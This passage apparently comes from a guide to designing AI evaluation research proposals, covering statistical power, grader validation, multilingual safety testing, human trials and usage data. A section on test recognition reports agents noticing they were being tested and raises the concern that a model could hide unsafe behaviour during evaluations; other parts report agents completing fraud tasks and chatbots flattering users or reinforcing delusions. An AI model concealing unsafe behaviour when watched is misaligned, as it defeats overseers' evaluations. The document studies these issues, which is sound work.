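Miller derives a slightly more general version of the formula for comparing two models on the same questions, and the same arithmetic applies to one model under two conditions. The formula is an approximation for a percentage difference like the one in the salary study. The researcher needs *B* and *W* separately only to plan the study, and can estimate them from a pilot with repeated replies. Once she has the full data, she can get the standard error by calculating the difference for each item and dividing the standard deviation of those *n* differences by √*n*.

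Pairing improves precision because whatever makes an item unusual affects both versions. The model will recommend a far higher salary to a surgeon than to a cleaner, but the surgeon's figure is high in both versions, so this cancels out when one is subtracted from the other. If the averages for each item have a correlation of 0.5 between the two conditions, and random variation between replies is negligible, pairing halves the variance of the estimate compared with using different items for each condition. A correlation of 0.95, which seems plausible for salaries, would reduce the variance by 95%.

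More repeats can't replace more items, because repeats reduce only *W*/*k*. The standard error stays above √(*B*/*n*) however large *k* becomes, since asking about nurses twenty more times doesn't show how the model answers about plumbers. In an example from Miller, 198 questions have right or wrong answers and range evenly from easy to hard. The table gives the smallest difference that each design would detect 80% of the time.

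| Questions | Replies per question and condition | Total replies | Smallest detectable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 198 | 1 | 396 | 12.9 points |
| 198 | 10 | 3,960 | 6.8 points |
| 198 | Unlimited | Unlimited | 5.7 points |
| 1,980 | 1 | 3,960 | 4.1 points |

Miller gives 13.2 and 7.5 points for the first two rows because the paper mistakenly puts the variance between items at 1/9. The paper's own assumptions imply a variance of 1/12, which the table uses.

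Repeated replies are worth buying when items are expensive. For a fixed budget, the best number of replies per version, *k*, is the square root of (*W*/*B*) × (cost of an item / cost of a pair of replies). If bilingual teachers charge $2 to check each translated question, a pair of replies costs $0.02, and *W* equals *B*, the best *k* is ten. When items cost almost nothing, one or two replies per version are usually enough.

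Seah and colleagues had two models attempt each hacking puzzle ten times. Uncertainty about the success rate fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off, so further repeats added little. A single attempt would still have been a poor guide to a model's performance on any one puzzle, because in the easier of the two puzzle sets, one model both succeeded and failed on 45 of the 79 puzzles.

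Some studies measure this inconsistency itself. Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam, a set of 544 simple prompts, tests whether a model answers everyday questions correctly every time (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*). A model that is right 95% of the time on a question will get it right ten times in a row only about 60% of the time. Measuring this kind of reliability takes many repeats, even when the formula for an average gives a small number.

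The formula also assumes that the items stand for a larger population. If the salary researcher tested every occupation in the official classification, there would be no others to generalise to, so *B* would drop out. The standard error would be √(*W*/(*kn*)), and extra repeats would reduce it as much as extra items. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, separates the two cases. As ExecutiveGov summarises its terms, benchmark accuracy is performance on a fixed set of questions and generalised accuracy is performance across a broader population of similar ones. Evaluators often report a plain average without saying which they mean, although the margins of error differ. Researchers can state which they mean when they define the estimand in their proposal.

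### The minimum detectable effect

The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true effect that a study of a given size would detect with a stated probability, usually 80%. At that probability and the usual 5% significance level, it is about 2.8 standard errors, the sum of 1.96 and 0.84. An estimate must lie at least 1.96 standard errors from zero to be significant. If the true effect were exactly that large, about half of all studies would miss the threshold by chance. If it were 0.84 standard errors larger, only 20% would miss it, because a fifth of a bell curve lies more than 0.84 standard deviations below its centre.

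The salary researcher has to test her estimate against the −2% in her hypothesis, not against zero. With a standard error of 0.5 points, she has an 80% chance of confirming the hypothesis only if the true gap is at least 3.4%. If the true gap were 2.5%, her hypothesis would be correct but her study would usually be inconclusive. She should calculate this before she applies, while she can still add occupations.

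Miller uses the same reasoning to suggest how many questions a benchmark should have. He calculates that detecting a difference of 3 points between two models takes 969 questions, and recommends at least 1,000. With the corrected variance, about 730 would be enough. Both calculations leave out random variation between replies, so a real study would need more questions or several replies to each.

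### Clustered items and multiple comparisons

The calculation treats *n* as the number of independent items, and many data sets have fewer of these than they appear to. Suppose the salary researcher writes five questions about each of 200 occupations, changing only the city. If the model favours male nurses in Leeds, it probably does so in Cardiff too, so her 1,000 questions give her much less information than 1,000 independent ones would. With *m* questions in each group and a correlation of *r* between differences in the same group, the effective number of questions is the total divided by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*. If the correlation were 0.5, she would have the equivalent of about 333 independent questions.

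Statisticians call such groups clusters, and ignoring them can greatly understate the standard error. Miller recalculated the standard errors for Anthropic models on a reading test called DROP, which asks 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. Allowing for clusters made the standard error about three times as large. A 95% interval that ignored clusters would therefore contain the true value in only about 48% of studies. The simplest remedy is to average the differences within each occupation and treat the 200 averages as the data.

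Multiple comparisons also raise the risk of a false positive. If the researcher tests for a gap in each of ten occupational groups and none exists, she has about a 40% chance of finding at least one significant result, assuming the tests are independent. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so each group would need a p-value below 0.5%. This raises the minimum detectable effect from 2.8 to about 3.65 standard errors. Each group also contains only 20 occupations, which makes its standard error about three times that of the full study. The smallest gap she could detect in a group is therefore about four times the smallest she could detect overall. With $1,000 of credits, she would do better to name the overall gap as her one primary outcome and present the group results as exploratory.

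### Checking an automated grader against people

A short program can extract a salary from a reply, but it can't judge whether the advice is timid. For judgments like this, researchers often use an automated grader, usually a second language model with written marking instructions. Human marking of 10,000 replies could cost more than the rest of the study. The Network's 2026 guidance calls comparing automated scores with human judgments on a representative sample one of the most important steps in moving from human to automated grading. It covers tests of what models can do and excludes tests of how they tend to behave, but this advice applies at least as strongly to tests of behavior, where right answers are harder to define.

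A proposal can describe the check in four steps:

1. Two people mark the same fifty replies independently, using the instructions that the grader will receive. If they often disagree with each other, the instructions need more work.
2. The researcher adjusts the grader's prompt on those replies until it agrees well with the people.
3. She draws a fresh random sample of about 200 replies, half from each condition. People mark them without seeing the grader's marks or knowing the condition.
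4. She reports how often the grader was too lenient and how often too strict, separately for each condition.

A sample of 200 replies is enough for a rough estimate of how often the grader and people disagree. If they disagree on 10% of the sample, the true rate probably lies between 6% and 14%.

The fourth step matters because some grading errors do little harm to a comparison, while others can create a false result. Suppose the grader correctly marks 90% of good replies and 90% of bad ones in both conditions. A true difference of 10 points will then appear as 8. Suppose instead that 80% of a model's replies are acceptable in both English and Japanese, and the grader passes all of them, but it also passes 10% of the bad replies in English and 60% of those in Japanese. The measured rates will be 82% for English and 92% for Japanese, a gap of 10 points where none exists.

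The researcher can correct for this if she knows the grader's error rates. If the grader passes a share *g* of good replies and a share *b* of bad ones, the true pass rate is (reported rate − *b*) / (*g* − *b*). For Japanese, (0.92 − 0.6) / (1 − 0.6) gives 80% again. But a sample of 100 Japanese replies would contain only about 20 bad ones, so her estimate of *b* could easily be off by 20 points. She may need to add more bad replies to the sample or have people mark all the Japanese data.

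High agreement can also be misleading. If 95% of replies are acceptable, a grader that passes everything agrees with people 95% of the time. Researchers therefore often report Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what is expected by chance and would be zero for this grader.

### What the joint testing exercises found about graders

The Network's second and third joint exercises provide some of the best public evidence on automated graders in languages other than English. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led the second, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), an initial report that the Network presented in Paris. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the full account. The models Mistral Large and Gemma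 2 answered up to 699 prompts in each of ten languages on privacy, crime, intellectual property and attempts to get round a model's safeguards. A model from a different family graded the replies, and then people who knew each language graded them too. The third exercise, which Seah and colleagues describe, tested models as agents. The Network published its results in July 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025).

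| Exercise | What the models did | Languages | Grading | Disagreement between grader and people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First: International Network of AI Safety Institutes | One model took tests of maths, reading and multilingual ability | Fourteen in the multilingual test | Comparison with known answers | Not measured |
| Second: Vij and colleagues | Two models answered harmful and harmless prompts | Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese, Telugu | One automated grader, then people | 18.9% in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin Chinese, 8.9% in Farsi, 8.3% in French and 6.7% in Korean; no more than 5% in the other four |
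| Third: Seah and colleagues | Two agents attempted 156 tasks per language involving fraud or leaks of sensitive information | English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese, Telugu | Two automated graders, then people | 15% to 36% for one grader and 23% to 41% for the other, depending on the language |

The hacking puzzles formed a separate strand of the third exercise, and the disagreement rates don't cover them.

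In the second exercise, the grader most often misjudged replies that opened with a warning and then gave harmful help. One user said he had a lock of hair from a man, whose name and address he gave, and asked whether he could DNA-test it. The model explained what the test would require and advised consulting a lawyer. The grader accepted this as factual and suitably cautious, but the human marker thought its tone and detail encouraged the user to go ahead. A researcher who studies refusals should include such replies in the validation sample.

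The percentages make the graders look more accurate than they were. People judged about 85% of one model's replies acceptable and 74% of the other's, so a grader that approved everything would have disagreed with them in roughly a fifth of cases. The 18.9% disagreement in Japanese is only slightly better. In the third exercise, the agents passed about 35% of tasks on average, so a grader that failed every attempt would have agreed with people about as often as the real graders did in their worst languages.

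True disagreement may also have been higher. After feedback from the second exercise, the Network moved the grader's marks to a separate sheet in the third so that they wouldn't influence the human markers, but markers could still consult them. Anyone who sees the grader's answer first is likely to agree with it more often, so a proposal should promise that the people who check the grader will not see its marks.

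Agents are probably harder to grade because the grader has to judge a series of actions as well as a final reply. Some agents began a malicious task and then paused to ask the user for details. People counted this as a failure because the agent had already started to comply, while some graders passed it because the agent hadn't finished. Graders were more lenient than people in most languages, but both graders were stricter than people in Mandarin Chinese, so no single correction would have worked across languages.

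The second exercise also shows the risk of multiple comparisons. Vij and colleagues were surprised that models handled privacy worse in English than in other languages. The share of acceptable responses was about 8% lower in English than in the best other language for one model, and about 14% lower for the other. But the best of nine results tends to be inflated by luck. If every language had a true rate of 80%, with 148 privacy prompts per language and independent results, the best of nine would score about 5 points above English on average. The 8% gap could easily be chance, though the 14% gap is harder to dismiss.

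Both reports base their multilingual results on a single run per model and language, and both treat those results as indicative. They are also limited as independent checks because, as Adan and colleagues point out, the institutes that led each exercise also ran the models, while Kenya's institute contributed marking and, later, new tasks. Running the models centrally does, however, keep the settings the same across languages.

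### When a model identifies the test

A model's output sometimes shows that it has recognised a test. In a fraud task from the third exercise, the agent had to invent an identity and apply for a US Social Security number. It did so, then described its work as an exercise with a fictional character and urged responsible use of such simulations. Seah and colleagues counted at least two such cases in English for one model and five for the other. They attribute many of them to artificial tools, such as an imitation of the code-sharing site GitHub that didn't accept GitHub's usual search terms.

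The exercise didn't test whether recognition changed what the agents did, and the effect could go either way. An agent might complete a harmful task because nobody would be hurt in a simulation, which would make the model look more dangerous than it is. Navaie worries that an advanced model could instead hide unsafe behaviour during an evaluation, which would make a pass poor evidence of safety.

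A paired design can measure the effect. The researcher writes each task in two versions, one with a giveaway such as a web address ending in "example.com" and one with realistic details, and runs both in a closed environment that no real message can leave. If the agent completes more fraudulent tasks when the giveaway is present, part of the measured danger comes from the artificial setting. Finding no difference would be weaker evidence that the setting has no effect, because the model might recognise both versions as tests. Before the main run, the researcher could ask the model in separate requests whether each version looks like a test, and rewrite any realistic version that it identifies as one.

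## Studies with human participants and studies of actual use

The salary experiment can show whether a model recommends lower pay to women, but not how much less they then ask for or how many people consult a chatbot about pay. To learn how advice changes behaviour, researchers have to study people, ideally in a randomised trial, and to learn how common such conversations are, they need records of how people use a deployed system.

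### A trial in which almost nobody succeeded

In a randomised trial, the researcher randomly assigns participants to receive the thing being tested or not. The groups then differ in ability, motivation and everything else only by chance, and the researcher can calculate how large a difference chance would plausibly produce.

Language models do better than experts on several written tests of biology, and governments and AI companies worry that the models could teach amateurs dangerous laboratory skills. Test scores can't show whether a model would help a beginner in a real laboratory. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues recruited 153 adults with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. The participants worked alone for eight weeks on five tasks that together imitated the production of a virus,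 using harmless materials. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to a group that could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 could use the internet on devices that blocked AI tools.

The primary outcome was whether participants completed three core tasks. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) did.

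The team had planned for success rates of 40.4% and 18.8%, at which 75 people per group would have given it a 90% chance of detecting the difference. With only nine successes in total, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models may have more than doubled the success rate or cut it by about three quarters. Hong and colleagues conclude that the models "did not substantially increase" completion. They observed no increase, but this endpoint can't rule out a substantial one. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%, the study would have needed about 250 people per group.

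Several secondary results suggest that the models helped. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3% of the internet group. The AI group also succeeded at this task about six days sooner, which was a statistically significant difference, and tended to complete more steps of each task. A statistical model that pooled all five tasks estimated a typical benefit of about 1.4-fold, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The team did not plan the pooled analysis in advance, so it is better treated as a reason to run a second trial.

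The only statistically significant difference in success rates was on the cell task, among the 128 people who attended nearly every session. Among them, 79.7% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 62.5% of the internet group. But attendance was not random, and the remaining participants would not be comparable if struggling beginners were more likely to give up in one group than in the other. The main analysis therefore counts everyone, including those who left early.

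The team guarded the trial well against its own bias. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each came from. After the trial, the team lowered the threshold for success in one task and replaced its planned statistical test because successes were rare. It made both changes before the analysts learned who had used AI, so the analysts could not have chosen them to favour a result.

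The study's weak point was its forecast, which overestimated how many participants would succeed. Outside experts and forecasters were also too optimistic, expecting success rates of 12.0% in the internet group and 27.0% in the AI group. A larger pilot might have shown the problem. Nearly all participants failed, and a primary endpoint that counted completed steps would have drawn information from them too.

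### Persuasion experiments with clearer results

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) also reports randomised experiments, and its results are much easier to interpret. The four experiments were preregistered and involved 6,923 people. Most of the team works at the University of Oxford or the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI.

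In the first three experiments, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, held a text conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes, and rated the proposal again. Participants were randomly assigned to talk with an AI model arguing for the proposal, a person arguing for it, or a chatbot discussing something unrelated to politics. Compared with the neutral chat, a conversation with an elite competitive debater raised agreement by 8.3 points. The AI models raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

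The fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with participants who had a neutral chat, those who had talked to professional fundraisers gave 6.6p more, and those who had talked to an AI gave 21.3p more.

These experiments gave clearer results than the biology trial in large part because of the outcome they measured. Every participant gave a rating between 0 and 100, while the biology trial recorded a yes or no for each novice, and nearly all were no. Asking for a rating before the conversation also let the team subtract most of the variation between people. The conversations were short enough for the team to collect 18,978 of them.

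A trial can also test explanations. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write messages of human length at human speed, it did no better than debaters who had received coaching (a difference of 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6). They attribute the AI's usual advantage to the number of factual claims it can fit into a conversation. This is plausible, but the restriction changed length and speed together, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

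In September 2026 the team contacted its participants again. Five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. In the donation experiment, neither effect was detectable after about four and a half months. An applicant who plans to measure an outcome only on the day of the experiment should claim only a same-day effect.

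### What a proposal for a trial must state

| | Hong and colleagues | Hackenburg and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 153 adults from the Boston area with little laboratory experience | 6,923 members of a paid survey site, and 295 human persuaders |
| Control condition | Internet access without AI | A neutral chat with an AI; human persuaders as a second comparison |
| Primary endpoint | Completion of three core tasks | Agreement with a policy; share of a £1 bonus given to charity |
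| Basis for the sample size | Power calculation from simulated success rates | Largest sample that the budget, timetable and survey site allowed |
| Consent | Written; participants could withdraw and keep their pay for time spent | Informed consent, without disclosure of whether the other party was human |
| Ethics approval | Advarra, a US review board | An Oxford ethics committee and a board at the AI Security Institute |

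The control condition needs the most thought because it determines what the result means. The control group in the biology trial could use the internet, as a novice normally would, so the trial measured what AI adds to a search engine. The same models would probably have looked more useful against a control group that had only textbooks. In the persuasion experiments, the neutral chat controlled for any effect of having a conversation and being asked twice. The comparison between AI and human persuaders also depends on the software. To keep AI text out, the team disabled copying and pasting and stopped human persuaders from typing while they waited for a reply. Both restrictions may have slowed them down.

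The salary researcher could use her API results in a randomized trial. She would recruit women, show them all the same imaginary job offer, and randomly assign them to read either the advice the model gave to "a woman" or the advice it gave to "a man". She would then record the salary each participant says she would ask for.

If the two pieces of advice differ by £800 and participants move halfway towards the figure they read, the true effect is £400. If the requests have a standard deviation of £8,000, she needs about 6,300 women per group for an 80% chance of detecting that effect. If she also asks for a figure before the advice, and the two figures have a correlation of 0.9, about 1,200 per group will be enough. At £2 each, the 2,400 participants would cost £4,800, while the API would cost very little because she can generate the advice beforehand. Credits therefore cover only a small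 part of the cost of a trial like this, and applicants should state in the proposal who will pay for the rest.

Consent is harder to arrange when full disclosure would change the behaviour under study. If the researcher told participants that some of them would see a lower figure, they would distrust the advice. She can tell them that the study concerns salary advice and that they may leave at any time, and explain the two versions afterwards so that nobody uses the lower figure in a real negotiation. An ethics committee, called an institutional review board in the United States, has to approve this plan before she recruits anyone. Her proposal should name the committee and give the application's current status.

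The results of some studies could also cause harm. Hong and colleagues had an ethics board approve their trial and an advisory board of biosecurity and virology specialists assess the risks of publication.

### Records held by the provider

Trial participants know they are in a study and do what the researchers ask, whereas the provider's records show what people do without a researcher's instructions, and on a far larger scale. The best-known analysis of this kind, from 2025, classified a sample of ChatGPT conversations when about 700 million people used the service each week. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, point out that such reports from OpenAI and Anthropic are limited because the companies choose the categories, infer users' demographics from their names, and publish only summary statistics, which outsiders can't reanalyse.

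Through the Economic Research Exchange, outside economists can work with some of these records themselves. Each selected project receives $25,000, plus $7,500 a month for a research assistant. The visiting researcher or the assistant must do the analysis, because OpenAI does not want its own economists to extract data on request. The first call closed in July 2026, and OpenAI has since named the selected researchers. Each of the form's data questions, mentioned earlier, requires a design decision.

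The level of detail needed in the data depends on the research question. Monthly totals by country would be enough for a study of how fast ChatGPT spreads. A study of how accountants use it during tax season needs weekly figures by occupation and type of task. OpenAI states that it will not share conversation data "under any circumstances", so a researcher who needs to read the accountants' questions can't get them from OpenAI.

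The unit of analysis is what the researcher counts, and the choice of unit can greatly change the result. For example, a sample might contain 90 light users with ten conversations each and ten heavy users with 300 each. If work accounts for 20% of the light users' conversations and 80% of the heavy users', it makes up 66% of all conversations, but the average share per user is 26%. Counting conversations suits a study of demand for computing, while averaging across users suits a study of the typical person.

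A researcher could link ChatGPT users to payroll records to see whether their pay changed after they started using it. But an employer, a job title and a town can identify someone even without a name. She could instead match usage data to pay data by occupation and region. This protects individuals better, but if pay rose in occupations where ChatGPT use is high, she would not know whether the users were the ones whose pay rose.

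An applicant should address privacy by asking for the least detailed data that would still work and explaining who could see it. Researchers can also analyze some data without seeing it. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes a pilot on the French video site Dailymotion that used software from the nonprofit OpenMined. The company gave outside researchers mock data on which to write their code. The researchers submitted the code with an explanation, and the company reviewed it and ran it on the real records. They found that the site's algorithm did not disproportionately promote highly suggestive videos. However, the company could refuse any question, and the researchers had to trust that the records were complete.

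### Confounding

OpenAI encourages Exchange applicants who make causal claims to go beyond correlations. The main obstacle is confounding, in which something else affects both whether people use a system and how they fare.

People who consult a chatbot before negotiating may ask for less than people who don't, even if the chatbot has no effect. Suppose junior staff ask for £30,000 and senior staff for £50,000, whether or not they use a chatbot. If 80% of the users are junior and only 40% of the others are, records would show that users ask for £34,000 on average and the others for £42,000.

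The researcher can remove this confounder by comparing juniors with juniors, but she can't do the same for one she hasn't measured, such as confidence. A better design uses differences in access that the users did not choose. Say a firm gives ChatGPT to its Leeds office in March and to its Cardiff office in September. Between February and August, weekly reports rise from 100 to 112 in Leeds and from 100 to 107 in Cardiff. The estimated effect is five reports a week, assuming that reports would otherwise have risen by the same amount in both offices. The researcher should state that assumption in her proposal and explain how she will check it, for example by comparing the offices over the year before March.

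### Data that users donate

Users can download their own chat histories, so researchers can collect conversations without the company's cooperation. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella recruited 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan through Clickworker, a site that offers small paid online tasks. Each person exported their complete ChatGPT history, and a program on their own computer removed names and contact details before the upload. The study collected 202,590 conversations from December 2022 to February 2026, along with participants' self-reported age and gender.

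The pair used automated classifiers with OpenAI's and Anthropic's published categories so that readers could compare the results with the companies' reports. Personal use made up 55% to 64% of conversations in every country, and coursework was about as common as work. Conversations in which people mainly expressed feelings or views grew from a few percent to roughly a fifth or more. This growth also appeared within individual users, so an influx of more talkative users was probably not the only cause. A second method, which grouped conversations by topic without fixed categories, found uses that the published categories had hidden, such as translation between Urdu and English in Pakistan and religious questions in Nigeria.

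These figures describe people who do paid online tasks and agreed to sell their chat history. Two thirds were men, and the share ranged from 45% in Brazil to 77% in India. They were less likely than adults in general to have office jobs, which probably lowered the share of chats about work. This is an example of selection, which occurs when people's chance of being in a data set depends on something related to the result. Unlike confounding, which distorts comparisons between groups, selection can distort even a simple percentage.

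Entry requirements can make selection stronger. In *Bowling with ChatGPT*, Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) collected about 138,000 conversations from 300 people in the United States and four European countries. To follow changes over time, they accepted only people with at least 100 conversations over at least 90 days. They found that the share of conversations in which a person took up at least one of ChatGPT's suggestions rose from about 11% to almost 50%. This finding applies to committed users, because people who tried ChatGPT for a week and gave up could not take part.

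Karnam and colleagues make a good case for using donated chats rather than WildChat, a large public collection of chats from a free chatbot. WildChat users knew beforehand that others would see what they wrote, so they may have held back. Donors wrote most of their messages before anyone asked for them. Also, only 837 of WildChat's 2.6 million users were active enough to meet the team's requirement for donors.

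Researchers can measure some of the selection bias in donated chat logs by also surveying people who refuse to donate. In *The Rise of AI Companions*, a 2025 study, 237 users of the chatbot site Character.AI donated their chat logs after completing a survey, while others completed only the survey. Donors were more often single, had used chatbots for longer and disclosed more about themselves. The paper is inconsistent about whether they also used chatbots more intensively. Its analysis of the logs includes a statistical correction that models who donates and adjusts the results accordingly, which helps only if that model is roughly right.

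Protecting donors' privacy can make it harder to judge selection bias. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026) used chat histories donated by 36 students at one American university. The researchers collected no information on age, gender or degree subject, which limited what a leak could expose but left them unable to say which subjects their sample covered. A proposal for a donation study should explain how it will balance donors' privacy against the need to describe the sample, and how it will handle information about friends, patients or colleagues who appear in the chats without having consented.

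### Audits of the deployed system

In an audit of a deployed system, the researcher sends her own prompts to the product the public uses. She controls the wording and doesn't have to assume that an API behaves like the product.

Models often score differently through an API than through a chatbot website. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) compared the two by putting the same questions to versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through both, within seconds of each other. The study used fresh accounts, turned off memory and, where possible, web search, and ran every question five times. On average, accuracy was 3.4 percentage points higher through the API, but the gap varied widely between tests, and on some tests accuracy was higher through the website. The largest gap was 28.4 points, for Claude Haiku 4.5 on a test of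 sycophancy, the tendency to side with the user.

Wang and colleagues added publicly circulated copies of the products' hidden instructions to their API requests, but the average gap fell only from 6.5 points to 6.4. Changing the temperature didn't help either. They could not confirm that each website ran exactly the model they had matched to it, so part of the gap may be a difference between models. In either case, a researcher can't rely on API results to describe the product.

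Long conversations can produce larger differences between the API and the website. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, had another model play a user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas for 20 turns. Research assistants pasted its messages into ChatGPT by hand. ChatGPT-4o flattered the user, escalated the mood or reinforced the delusion nearly twice as intensively through the API as on the website. ChatGPT-5 behaved slightly worse on the website. When the team tested the same API model name two months apart, the results reversed. Each condition had only 14 conversations, and the two human graders agreed only moderately, so the exact ratios are uncertain. Still, researchers can't assume that an API test will overstate these behaviors rather than understate them.

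The two routes can also differ in ways an accuracy score would miss. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026) compares the web pages behind each route's product recommendations. ChatGPT's own site relied mainly on editorial and review pages, while the API relied more on manufacturer and brand pages.

Auditing a chatbot through its website is slow, and the provider's terms may forbid automated audits. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) gives conditions for auditing a copy built through an API instead. The auditor should know the underlying model, the hidden instructions and any external filters, and should check how closely the copy matches the original. The salary researcher could make this check by running 50 of her 200 questions by hand in ChatGPT. This would test the product her participants might use, but she would still have written the questions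 herself.

### The Meta election studies

The best-known attempt to combine a randomised trial with a company's records began in 2020, when Meta, then called Facebook, agreed to work with outside academics on the effects of Facebook and Instagram during the US presidential election. Talia Stroud of the University of Texas at Austin and Joshua Tucker of New York University led the academic side. Company staff ran the experiments on the platforms and handled the raw data, while the academics had the final say over the analysis plans and the text of the papers. The teams preregistered the studies. Meta did not pay the academics and could not block a paper because it disliked the findings.

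In one experiment, researchers randomly assigned some consenting users to see posts in chronological order instead of the order chosen by the usual algorithm. Over three months, those users spent less time on the platforms and saw more untrustworthy content, but their political attitudes did not measurably change.

Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin–Madison observed the project as an independent rapporteur. Writing in *Science* in 2023, he judged the research rigorous and trustworthy but did not think the project should be a model for later collaborations. He wrote that the academics had been independent only by Meta's permission. The company controlled the data, and its staff knew far more than the academics about what the data contained.

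In a 2024 letter to *Science*, Chhandak Bagchi, Przemyslaw Grabowicz and colleagues showed that Facebook had made emergency changes to its algorithm after the election, while the experiment was running. The changes reduced misinformation in the ordinary feed, which the control group saw. Readers of the original paper might therefore conclude that the usual algorithm protects people from misinformation better than it does. Meta replied that it had announced its election measures publicly at the time.

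The reply addresses the charge of secrecy but not the scientific problem. Because users were assigned at random, the experiment is still a fair comparison of the two feeds as they were in late 2020, but it doesn't compare the time-ordered feed with the algorithm Facebook used in normal months. An AI company could just as easily change its model or filters during a collaboration, so a proposal should ask for a dated log of every change that affects participants and the right to publish it.

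Exchange researchers analyze the data themselves, which should make them less dependent on company staff than the Meta academics were. They still see only the data that OpenAI approves, and they have to coordinate publication with the company.

### When trials and records disagree

A trial can show that a system caused a change among the people who took part, while records of use can show who uses it, how often and for what. When the two seem to conflict, either may be misleading, but they may also be measuring different things.

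In the biology trial, for example, participants in the AI group who used the models more did not succeed significantly more often at the cell task. Hong and colleagues count this as evidence against the idea that more use simply brings more success. However, participants chose how much to use the models, so this part of the analysis is observational. People who run into trouble probably ask for more help, which could hide a real benefit. A researcher with only usage records would face the same problem and have no control group for comparison.

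Trials have the opposite weakness, because they create the exposure whose effects they measure. Hackenburg and colleagues paid people to discuss politics with a stranger, and they acknowledge that such long and attentive conversations would be hard to reproduce elsewhere. Records of actual use might show that hardly anyone has such conversations. The AI could then have a large effect per conversation but a small effect on an election.

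The salary researcher could use both kinds of evidence. Suppose her trial finds that women who read the lower advice ask for £400 less, and usage records show that 2% of women with a job offer consult a chatbot about pay. If the result carries over to real negotiations, the average loss across all women with an offer is £8. A union adviser helping one of those chatbot users would care about the £400 figure, while an economist studying the national pay gap would want the £8 average.

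## Showing why the study needs the access it asks for

The salary researcher can produce the union adviser's £400 figure with an ordinary API account and a trial she pays for. To produce the economist's £8 average, she also needs the company's usage records, so that figure is her only reason to ask for them.

Applicants can test any request the same way, by naming a result they could not obtain with the next lower level of access. "We need the model's reasoning to understand its behaviour" fails because it names no result. A better version would be "The replies show that the model recommends less to women, and its reasoning will show how often it mentioned the user's sex before replying." EU law sets a comparable condition for researchers who want data from the largest online platforms.

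### From published data to training records

The table starts with access that needs no help from the provider and ends with access that only the provider can arrange. The questions are invented, and S again stands for a named snapshot.

| Access | A question that needs it | What a lower level would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Published data | How do people word requests for salary advice? | Nothing is lower |
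| Open-weight model | Can a language model's internal state reveal a user's sex when its advice never mentions it? | Published chats come without a model to experiment on |
| Paid API | Does S recommend lower salaries to women? | An open-weight model is a different model |
| Free credits | None | Credits buy the same access as a bank card |
| Retired snapshot | Has the gap narrowed since last year's model? | The ordinary API no longer offers last year's model |
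| Output probabilities | How likely is a particular reply that S gives about once in a million times? | Nobody can afford to sample enough replies |
| Fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) | Did safety training remove an ability from S, or does S just decline to use it? | A refusal looks the same in both cases |
| Reasoning traces | How often does S mention the user's sex in its reasoning before it recommends a lower figure? | The reply contains only the figure and some advice |
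| Weights and training records | Did the training data include the salary survey that the study uses as a benchmark? | A model can repeat a survey's figures without having seen the survey |

An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the weights, so anyone with suitable computers can run it. It comes near the top of the table because researchers can use it without permission and see far more of it than of a model behind an API. They can retrain it and record its activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. A researcher whose question is about language models in general should usually start with an open-weight model. If the question is about a closed model, a pilot on an open one can still show that the method works before she asks a company for anything.

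Free credits pay for the use of public models, so no research question requires them, and they don't help someone who needs reasoning traces. An applicant who requests credits should explain how a smaller budget would weaken the study. For example, if the salary study covered only a quarter of the occupations, the true gap would have to be 4.8%, rather than 3.4%, for the study to have an 80% chance of confirming its hypothesis.

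A researcher who asks for output probabilities may need special access or may only need money for more replies, depending on the research question. A model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a reply gives the probability of that exact reply. If each answer is a single token and the model doesn't reason first, the probabilities from one request per question and condition give the same precision as unlimited replies. But in Miller's example of 198 questions, ten replies per question and condition come fairly close to that precision and cost about $40 at one cent a reply, so the researcher hardly needs special access.

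But to have a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-a-million reply at least once, she would need about three million requests, which would cost $30,000 at the same price. With the probabilities, she could almost immediately calculate how likely the reply is, but only for the exact wording she specifies, not for every reply with the same meaning. If the model reasons before it answers, the result also applies only to the particular reasoning that came first.

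A study that uses reasoning traces needs a carefully worded question, because a trace is itself text the model generated and may leave out what influenced the answer. A researcher can count how often traces mention the user's sex, but she can't conclude that sex played no part in an answer just because the trace doesn't mention it.

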